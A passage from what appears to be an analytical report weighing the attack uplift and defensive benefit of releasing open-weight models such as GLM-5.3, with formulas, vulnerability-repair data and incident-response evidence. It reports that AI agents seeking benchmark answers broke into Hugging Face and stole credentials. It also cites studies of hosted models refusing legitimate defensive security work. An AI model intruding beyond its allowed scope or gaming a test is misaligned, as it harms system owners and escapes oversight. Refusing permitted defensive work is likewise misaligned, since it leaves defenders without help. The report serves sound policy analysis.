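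But running a large open model on one's own machines takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Stored at eight bits each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models fits on one. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. The GLM-5.3 model card lists 410,074 downloads in a month, but a download may never lead to a working installation.

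Most small users will therefore rent a copy from a hosting company, which removes some of the reasons for wanting open weights. A clinic that rents GLM-5.3 again sends its data to an outside firm, and a criminal who rents it again depends on a company that could close his account, although he can look for a less careful one. Compressed versions need less memory, and smaller models eventually catch up. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. An assessor should therefore count the benefit to a small user from the date that user can run or rent the model, which may be well after the weights go online.

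### Calculating what a release adds over time

Substitutes keep arriving after the release date, so what a release adds shrinks as people obtain other models. Commey expresses this in a short formula. By time t, a release has added to a group's expected capability

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group, t is the time since release in years, and e is the constant 2.718. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the rate at which the group would obtain an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model. A higher rate means a shorter wait, and the average wait is 1/λ years.

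Commey assumes that a group without a substitute is equally likely to get one in any month, however long it has waited. The chance that it has one by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the model, the chance of having the capability is 1. Publishing the model therefore raises this chance by e^(−λt), which is the chance that the group would still have been without a substitute. Multiplying that by q gives the formula for the expected gain.

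Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, with q set to 1, after one year the release has added 0.387 to the attackers and 0.497 to the defenders. Defenders gain more because, without the release, more of them would still have nothing as good. The table gives this case and three others, all at one year.

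| Case | Attackers' q and λ | Defenders' q and λ | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes somewhat faster | 1; 0.95 | 1; 0.70 | 0.387 | 0.497 |
| Same rates, with the usefulness values in Commey's baseline | 1.10; 0.95 | 0.95; 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 1; 0.2 | 1; 1.5 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster but the model is far more useful to them | 5; 2 | 1; 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

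With rates of 0.2 and 1.5, attackers gain about 3.7 times as much from the release as defenders do. This could happen in a country where most defenders already subscribe to good closed models and attackers are cut off from them. The last row shows that defenders with slow access to substitutes can still gain less than attackers if the model is mainly good for attacking.

All of these rows concern sophisticated attackers. An opportunistic attacker with no realistic substitute has a rate close to zero, and since e⁰ is 1, the release adds almost the model's full usefulness, q. So even in the first row, where defenders gain more than state agencies do, the release may help an opportunistic attacker more than either. The resulting harm depends on how many such attackers there are and what they can do with the model.

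λ depends directly on the list of substitutes. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, Commey adds their rates together. Suppose a criminal group's rate of 0.95 consists of 0.50 for access through intermediaries, 0.30 for rival open models and 0.15 for theft. If closed-model companies shut out the intermediaries, the rate falls to 0.45 and the release adds 0.638 instead of 0.387. The uplift from an open model therefore depends partly on how well other companies guard their closed models.

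Hardware also affects who can use a released model. The formula treats a published model as usable on the first day, and Commey uses other terms, including q, to cover the remaining differences in people's ability to use it. If only 60% of defenders can run or rent the model, their gain in the first row drops from 0.497 to about 0.30, which is less than the attackers' gain.

The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, giving attackers and defenders a new substitute on the same day. Anyone assessing another AI model during those eleven days could have included the 27 July date in the comparison case. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes shocks that affect everyone at once and ignores partial substitutes. GLM-5.2 was probably a partial substitute for many users of GLM-5.3.

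More importantly, nobody has measured these rates. Commey calls the values illustrative and lists as unknown how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders need to obtain an adequate substitute. A six-month lag between open and closed models compares release dates, so converting it into a rate of 2 per year would ignore that a hospital may take far longer than a criminal group to get a newly published model working. Until someone collects better evidence, an assessor should try a range of rates for each group. If the model is equally useful to both sides and their rates are anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per year, a release adds between 0.14 and 0.82 of the model's usefulness after one year, and either side can gain more.

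## Measuring the help in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

In Commey's formula, q stands for the model's usefulness to a group, and its value has so far been assumed. For software maintainers, an assessor can estimate q from the additional flaws they repair because of the model and from the attacks those repairs prevent. Both are harder to measure than the number of flaws a model finds, which developers usually announce.

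### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

Finding and fixing a vulnerability takes seven steps. First, the model reads the code or runs the program and lists places where something looks wrong. Somebody then filters out reports that are plainly false or repeat one another. The next step is to confirm the problem by reproducing it, often with an input that crashes the program, and working out whether an attacker could reach it. An outside finder then discloses the flaw privately to the maintainers, who write a patch, test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release a new version.

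In the zip-archive example, the model cut the time to find the flaw from forty days to four. If the remaining steps take thirty days either way, the fix comes out after thirty-four days instead of seventy, so the whole process is only about twice as fast. If the model sends twenty flaw reports at once to the same two volunteers, most of the reports will have to wait.

Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, documents the volunteers' side of this work for curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. (A CVE is a public reference number for a known flaw.) A team of seven experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week. Assessing one report took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Only a small fraction of the reports were real vulnerabilities. For those, the team agreed with the reporter on what triggers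 the flaw, rated its severity and drafted a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem.

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to AI-found flaws after the first step. It uses its Claude models to search open-source software and pays six security firms to check some of the results. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

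| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had patched about 12% of all 5,087, which is less than 2% of the candidates. An assessor who counted all 37,966 candidates as repairs would overstate the number of repairs about sixtyfold.

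The firms' 94% confirmation rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair because, for example, the affected code is hard to reach, so it can't be read as the share of findings worth fixing. Anthropic also may not have been responsible for all 629 patches. Its *About this dashboard* defines a patched finding as one where a patch landed after the report was sent, and some of those patches may have been responses to somebody else's report.

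The count of patches, by contrast, understates the help from recent findings, because a flaw reported in October has had little time to be fixed by 2 November. A better measure would be how many of the flaws reported in one month had a released fix three or six months later.

### What became of the announced flaws

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a similar headline number. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. According to noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), Z.ai's public register rated 1,097 of them critical or high, though SC Media called the same group medium to high. On 18 August the register listed 53 findings as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, with their details still secret. Neither account gives the number of vulnerabilities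 that maintainers had confirmed or fixed. The 2,436 findings are therefore evidence that the model can suggest flaws, but an assessor cannot yet estimate how many repairs they led to.

It is also unclear how much of the work the model did. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. These submitters are specialists, and noze interprets the totals as the output of a coordinated disclosure programme rather than of a model. Axios credited Z.ai's GLM models in general with finding the flaws. All of these findings predate the release of the weights, so none count as a benefit of the release, although they suggest what other defenders might achieve with the weights.

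GLM-5.3's high CyberGym score does not show how well it finds new vulnerabilities. As noze explains, a CyberGym task asks the model to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, which is easier than finding a new one. When AI agents in the CyberGym study looked for new flaws, they produced 759 crashes. Only 35 still occurred in the latest versions of the programs, and checking by hand left nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or one for every 84 crashes. Those agents used 2025 models. GLM-5.3 would presumably do better, but how much better still has to be measured.

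Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, has produced larger numbers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. By October the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure came from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Neither total comes with a repair rate.

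The repair rate that people usually quote comes from Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without the details.

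The first of Anthropic's reasons should have mattered less over time, but in November only 12% of all reported flaws had patches. The November figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it covers every severity and includes thousands of newer reports, but it gives no sign that maintainers are catching up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. The security company counted only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave 217 as the project's total number of fixes. That is probably too low, since the ledger covers only 7,349 findings and Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 fixes on the same date,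 but even 629 is a small number.

Organisations that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on public sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to ownership, because a company fixing its own code does not have to disclose flaws to volunteers. The same model could therefore provide a large defensive benefit at a browser maker and very little at a library with two unpaid maintainers, so an assessor needs a separate repair rate for each.

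### Automatic repair and open weights

If volunteers lack time to write patches, perhaps the model can write them too. The best controlled test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws.

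The contest's patch rate of 43 out of 54 is far higher than 629 out of 5,087, but a contest patch was finished once it passed the organisers' checks. A maintainer also has to decide whether the change suits the project, put it into a release and support it for years. According to The Hacker News, tests by 1Password and Veracode show that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems. The contest still shows that drafting a patch no longer has to be the slow step. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the teams relied largely on hosted models.

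There is little evidence about defenders using open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models in benchmarks that covered finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. Graphistry said it was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want near-frontier performance in security work. These results suggest that defenders could substitute an open model for a closed one, but they do not measure how many vulnerabilities were fixed.

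Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect open models to help mainly with parts of the job, such as discarding weak candidate vulnerabilities, drafting patches or examining private code that a company cannot send to an outside service. The last use is the strongest case for crediting a model's release with a defensive benefit, because it requires weights that the company can run itself. Nobody has yet published how many repairs this use produces.

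### What a validated fix costs

"Bugonomics" is Pesoli and colleagues' word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing security flaws. Their main point is that an assessor should divide the cost of a search by the flaws that maintainers accept, and leave the number of reports out of the denominator. In simplified form:

cost per accepted flaw = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × s)

The costs are G for generating the reports, V for checking them, R for preparing patches and tests, and T for the maintainers' own review and release work. N is the number of reports, and s is the share that describe real vulnerabilities.

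They apply this to an earlier search of Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files over two weeks. Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so s was 19.6%, or about five reports for each accepted flaw. Neither company published the costs, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for running the model, and half an hour to two hours of checking per report at $100 to $250 an hour. The model would then cost $227 to $909 per accepted flaw and the checking $255 to $2,545. The total is roughly $480 to $3,450, excluding the cost of writing and releasing a patch. These figures are illustrative, but they show that checking can easily cost more than running the model.

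A cheaper model can therefore make fixes more expensive. Suppose two models each find the same 22 real flaws. The first costs $20,000 to run and produces 112 reports. The second costs $2,000, but only 5% of its reports describe real flaws, so it produces 440 reports to find the 22. Each report takes an hour to check, and each real flaw takes eight hours to patch, test and release. This work costs $150 an hour.

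| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Checking reports | $16,800 | $66,000 |
| Patching, testing and releasing | $26,400 | $26,400 |
| Cost per fix | about $2,870 | about $4,290 |

The cheap model saves $18,000, which pays for checking 120 extra reports. It costs less overall only if it finds the 22 flaws in fewer than 232 reports.

For volunteers, the hours matter more than the dollars. Each fix takes about 13 hours of people's time with the expensive model and 28 with the cheap one. A project with 100 hours to spare would get seven or eight fixes with the expensive model and three or four with the cheap one, however many flaws either model could find. Pesoli and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

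A cheap open model could still be better value, because software can do some of the checking. If an automatic test checked each of the cheap model's reports and rejected 328 false ones, people would have only 112 left to check. The cost per fix would fall to about $2,050, plus the cost of the tests, and the cheap model would be the better value. Mozilla did something similar for Firefox 150, where Mythos Preview worked inside a system that generated test cases, removed duplicates and tracked each bug through to release. An assessor of GLM-5.3 would therefore want to know what share of its reports survive such tests on real code, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

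### Whether an attacker would have found the flaw

A released fix prevents no harm if no attacker would have found the flaw. The rediscovery rate is the chance that somebody else independently finds the same flaw within a given time, and it can change the defensive credit by a factor of ten.

The usual estimates of how often different people find the same flaw come from two 2017 studies. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile of this kind within a year. The exploits and the flaws behind them survived for 6.9 years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and the Android operating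 system. They found that 15% to 20% were independently rediscovered within a year. The gap is unsurprising because RAND's flaws came from a private collection whose owners had reason to choose ones that others would miss, whereas many researchers were searching the same browsers for rewards.

Both estimates describe people searching with the tools of the time. If thousands of people now ask similar models to search the same code, they should find the same flaws more often. Lang (2026), in the security mailing list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that the software company Red Hat was already seeing independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Tarreau (2026) wrote in the same discussion that he increasingly treats flaws found by language models as already known. Another message, from ROI AI (2026), quotes an Oracle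 engineer who lists the Linux kernel and several widely used internet address servers among the projects that seem to agree.

VulnCheck's figures show that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to about 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws while they wait in the ledger. That may be right, but such a sudden jump could also mean that Anthropic had only just begun labelling duplicates. The rise cannot be treated as the rate at which other people rediscover flaws, and no one seems to have measured that rate for vulnerabilities found by AI.

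There is some evidence against near-total overlap. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes a search by AISLE's AI system in late August. Stenberg had just posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool showed an empty list. AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. Fort is advertising his company's product, but Stenberg's post establishes the order of events. Different systems evidently still miss vulnerabilities that others find, even in code that many people have examined.

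Suppose defenders use a released model to fix 100 flaws, attackers would exploit one in ten of the flaws they find, and the period of interest is one year. Other defenders are also searching, with the tools they would have had anyway, and are as likely as attackers to find any given flaw.

At a rediscovery rate of 6%, close to RAND's, attackers would have found six of the 100 flaws. Other defenders would almost never have found the same ones first, so the fixes prevent about 0.6 attacks. At 60%, attackers would have found 60 flaws, but other defenders would also have found 36 of those, 18 of them before attackers did. That leaves 42 flaws and about 4.2 prevented attacks. The tenfold higher rate raises the number of prevented attacks only about sevenfold, because other defenders would have fixed more of the flaws when they were easier to find. A longer period would raise both estimates, especially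 the lower one, since the flaws RAND studied often survived for years.

The rate has to be the one that would hold without the release. Suppose attackers would find 6% of the flaws with existing tools and 60% with the newly published model. The release should still be credited with preventing about 0.6 attacks rather than 4.2, since most of the danger at the 60% rate would come from the release itself. The repairs also stop attackers from using the new model against those 100 flaws, but that effect belongs in the estimate of uplift, as a limit on how much the model helps them. The higher figure would be right only if attackers could already find 60% of the flaws with substitutes such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

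The assumption that attackers use one in ten of the flaws they find is also a guess. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two (0.45%) of the 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. Pesoli and colleagues cite an estimate that, by the end of 2025, attackers had used about 1% of all the flaws given CVEs that year, so 0.45% is low but not extraordinary. The figure also cannot show what would have happened without the repairs, because attackers have less chance to exploit a flaw that maintainers fix in time.

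### Maintainers' experience of AI reports

By October 2026, the AI-generated reports sent to curl were no longer the nonsense that people had complained about early on. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that the reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring them would betray curl's users. But accurate reports take more time to handle than nonsense, because somebody has to act on them.

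Vulnerability reports have become more numerous but not correspondingly more severe. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic itself rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low severity and one medium, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). VulnCheck looked at 34 of the reports that were public by 9 November. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate, but it is a weak reason, because the security firms had not checked these reports and a rejected vulnerability can still be a real bug. Still, the maintainers had to work through 25 reports to find six low-severity vulnerabilities.

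The curl project had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately without it. If he is right, the service saved curl some repeated correspondence but led to few extra repairs.

Other projects have the same trouble. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects that keep flaws secret for at most 90 days. In the mailing-list discussion, Stanley (2026) described their processes as "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to stop handling AI-found flaws in secret, partly because of the volume and partly because others would find them anyway.

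Since 26 October, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that the key maintainers were overloaded and saw no end to the reports. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most future reports will be public before a fix exists. Outsiders can then help to assess and fix the flaws, but attackers can also read the reports.

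## Measuring the help in threat analysis and incident response

Threat analysis means reading logs, malicious programs and other traces of an attack to learn what the attacker did and who was affected. Incident response means using those findings to lock the attacker out and repair the damage. If a clinic's receptionist opens a malicious zip file, the clinic needs to know which patient records the attacker copied and which passwords to change. With a model that reads logs quickly, the clinic could find out sooner.

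This kind of help protects people more directly than finding a software flaw does. The clinic can change its passwords the same afternoon, without waiting for two volunteers to write a patch and thousands of users to install it.

### What attackers gain from the same skill

Defensive credit may also be easier to justify here, because reconstructing an attack mainly helps the victim. An accurate timeline of a break-in at one clinic doesn't let anyone break into another, whereas a criminal can use a newly found flaw against everyone who runs the software.

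Other parts of threat analysis do help attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) draws on misuse reports from AI companies and lists analysing defensive capabilities among the ways that advanced hacking groups use language models. An attacker who knows which events set off an alarm can avoid them. Someone who takes apart a captured attack program to block it also learns how to reuse it. A thief who has copied a company's logs can search them for passwords just as the company would.

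An assessor should therefore rate these tasks separately. Timelines and lists of affected customers need little or no deduction, while studying malware or alarm systems needs a larger one. But developers can't release only the harmless capabilities. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 to read logs also gets its ability to exploit security flaws, which the assessor has to count as uplift for attackers.

### The Hugging Face response

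The best-documented case of defenders using an open-weight model comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's systems with no human directing it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a data-processing machine, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

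Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. But it did not rate the alert as serious enough to call in staff, which delayed the response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Once involved, the security team shut down the vulnerable component and cut off network access. The agent's last action came on 13 July, four and a half days after its first.

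Hugging Face's team had to explain a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, and most of the agent's actions had failed, as Fortune (2026) reported. The team first sent the material to hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked it because it contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside company. The team used this model to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

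GLM-5.2's most concrete contribution was helping to decode data that the agent had split into pieces, scrambled with a key and compressed. With GLM-5.2's help, the team worked out the scheme and recovered the key, which had leaked into the logs. They then found about four times as many stolen secrets as a plain search of the logs had. This probably prevented less harm than one would expect from a fourfold increase, because Hugging Face also replaced credentials as a precaution, including some for clusters that the agent had not directly accessed.

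On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion while the company was testing their hacking skills with refusals reduced. The models were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark that tests how well models exploit flaws.

The case shows that an open-weight model can do useful work on a real intrusion when hosted models refuse. It is much weaker evidence of how much time the model saved, because no second team analysed the same logs by hand, with an older open model, or with a hosted model that accepted the material. Hugging Face said that the analysis took hours and would usually have taken days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of an expert panel, says it took about a day, compared with three or four before. Rob T. Lee, one of the panellists, pointed out that investigators could do the same work without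 AI, but more slowly.

The published accounts also do not show that GLM-5.2 shortened the intrusion. The log runs up to the agent's last actions, so the team must have done at least part of the analysis after locking the agent out. The analysis could not settle everything, because the agent had left behind benchmark code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, as Lee wrote in a separate piece for the SANS Institute.

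Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised them for letting defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In its own account, however, the company was fairly restrained and said that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble.

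Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in the July response, so the response supports crediting that release, not GLM-5.3. A marginal risk assessment should credit GLM-5.3 only for analysis that GLM-5.2 would have done more slowly or less accurately.

### How often hosted models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) provide a larger body of evidence on refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which analyses 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't help" or "against my guidelines" and counted any match as a refusal.

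The program counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Refusal rates also varied greatly by task.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Tightening a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
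| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis, which seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience, is partly a result of how Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts. They put each prompt in the first category it matched, and log analysis came last, so a question about traces of malware in a log counted as malware analysis. Hugging Face was also submitting large batches of real attack commands, which are more likely to trigger a filter than a student's single question.

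Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending "blue team", and 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the prompt contained a word like "exploit", the rate was 50.0% with such a statement and 28.7% without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat these statements as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely. When the researchers removed the statement from refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second try.

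The program also counted too many refusals. Three of the researchers read 200 of the answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had marked 50%. An assessor can't use this sample to scale down the overall rate, because the program marked only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so the sample was clearly not typical. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds.

For a release decision in late 2026, the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now. Users with ordinary accounts may now get more refusals. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that the company's generally available models block most cyber work to limit misuse. The study also does not estimate how much time the teams lost to refusals. A student can reword a question in a minute, but an automated agent working through thousands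 of events may skip the refused ones without anybody noticing.

### Security models and tests of investigation

Most small organisations could not run GLM-5.2 themselves, but a smaller model might be enough for some of the work. Webb, an incident responder, tested small local models when Llama 2 was current and found that they mostly did poorly, though more specialised training helped.

In 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters that the company had trained further on security text. In Cisco's tests of security knowledge, it did about as well as a general Llama model almost nine times its size. Foundation-Sec-8B is small enough to fit on one good graphics card, so a hospital could run it on its own premises.

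In knowledge tests, a model answers questions such as which type of weakness a described flaw belongs to. A good score doesn't show that the model can follow an intruder through thousands of log entries. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, from 2025, comes closer to testing that skill. A model has to search the logs of eight simulated attacks to answer 589 questions about them. The best model in the original study earned about 37% of the available points. Current models would presumably do much better, but the test measures correct answers, not how much time a model saves an analyst.

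An assessor could measure that time by giving several teams the same recorded intrusion. One team would work by hand, and the others would use GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or a hosted model that accepts the material. The assessor would record how long each team took to list the stolen credentials and how many it missed. The misses matter because a single missed password can let the attacker back in.

### From hours saved to defensive credit

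Analyst hours saved are the easiest benefit to measure, but they do not by themselves reduce harm. Suppose four analysts, each working eight hours a day, finish investigating an intrusion in one day instead of three and a half. They save 80 hours. This reduces wage costs, but it counts as defensive credit only if the analysts spend the time on other intrusions that would otherwise have done damage.

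Containing an intrusion sooner reduces harm directly. For this part of the credit, an assessor can multiply four numbers:

credit = intrusions per year × share in which the released model speeds up containment × hours saved in each × harm per hour

The share of intrusions in which a released model helps is usually much smaller than the share of organisations that would like to use it. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 serious intrusions a year. In 200 of them, the victim cannot use a hosted model, because the provider refuses the material or the victim is not allowed to send it outside the organisation. Only 50 of those 200 victims can run a large open model. Half of the 50 need the analysis before they can lock the attacker out, which leaves 25 intrusions, or 2.5% of the total. Each hour of an attacker's access does $2,000 of damage.

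| | GLM-5.2 compared with work by hand | GLM-5.3 compared with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis time without the release | 84 hours | 24 hours |
| Analysis time with the release | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| Intruder access prevented in 25 intrusions | 1,500 hours | 100 hours |
| Defensive credit per year | $3 million | $200,000 |

The 84 and 24 hours roughly follow the SANS panel's figures, and the other numbers are assumptions. GLM-5.3's users finish sooner than GLM-5.2's, but GLM-5.3 gets a fifteenth of the credit because most of the saving was already available.

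The share that needs local processing is especially uncertain. Confidentiality is the most durable reason to process data locally, because a hosted model has to receive the data even if its provider relaxes its filters. Logs may contain working passwords or patients' names, and evidence of an unknown software flaw can be very valuable to criminals. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that deals in such flaws, said it searches for them with local models so that the material never leaves its control, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, adds that local models avoid providers' rate limits and can be cheaper for large volumes of data. DeGrazia teaches a course on using local models for investigations but advises against relying on them alone.

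Many organisations with confidential data still could not use the weights in an emergency. They would need the hardware and somebody who had already practised with the model, and Cybersecurity News doubts that most have either. Incident-response firms could help by keeping a tested model ready for all their clients, so an assessor should survey those firms as well as the victims.

### Verified access to hosted models

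Hosted models could do much of this work if providers recognised genuine responders. After the July incident, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, went too far in arguing that no leading provider offered responders a verified way past the safeguards (SecureWorld, *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*). Anthropic and OpenAI already ran programmes that gave vetted security professionals access with fewer refusals, and OpenAI's permitted malware analysis. But InternetUA reported that verified users could still get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Anthropic expanded its programme to three levels of access in October.

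Verified access has a large safety advantage, because the provider can help a hospital's investigators without removing the refusals for everybody else. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test with 1,849 cyber misuse prompts in which the leading open-weight model gave violating answers 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. Verified access may also suit a small clinic better than open weights if the clinic has no machine to run them.

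An exception process can come too late. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the two companies had been in contact about the intrusion, when Hugging Face's analysis was already under way. Lee therefore argues that an exception process is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. This is persuasive for a victim that applies in the middle of an attack, but less so for one whose provider approved and tested its access months earlier, since setting up a local model also takes preparation.

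Verification doesn't help organisations that aren't allowed to send their data to an outside provider, and relying on a provider can be awkward even for those that are. If Hugging Face had used a verified OpenAI account in July, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, possibly before either company knew those models were responsible.

An assessor should therefore exclude from the credit any intrusion in which the victim could have used verified access in time. If that applied to 15 of the 25 intrusions in the example, GLM-5.2's credit would fall from $3 million to $1.2 million a year, and GLM-5.3's from $200,000 to $80,000.

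## Measuring the help in biosurveillance

Biosurveillance is the monitoring of people, animals and the environment for signs of an outbreak, whether natural or deliberate. Its analysts have to find a few important traces among an enormous number of ordinary ones, much as Hugging Face's team had to in its logs. A model that finds the traces faster reduces harm only if health officials hear about the outbreak sooner and act on it.

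### From a sewage sample to a response

On 9 March 2026, an American wastewater network called CASPER collected a sewage sample that turned out to contain measles virus. A local public health partner heard about it on 16 March. In *Building a Three Day Early Warning* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that helps run the network, called those seven days CASPER's best time so far and said the usual time was about fourteen days.

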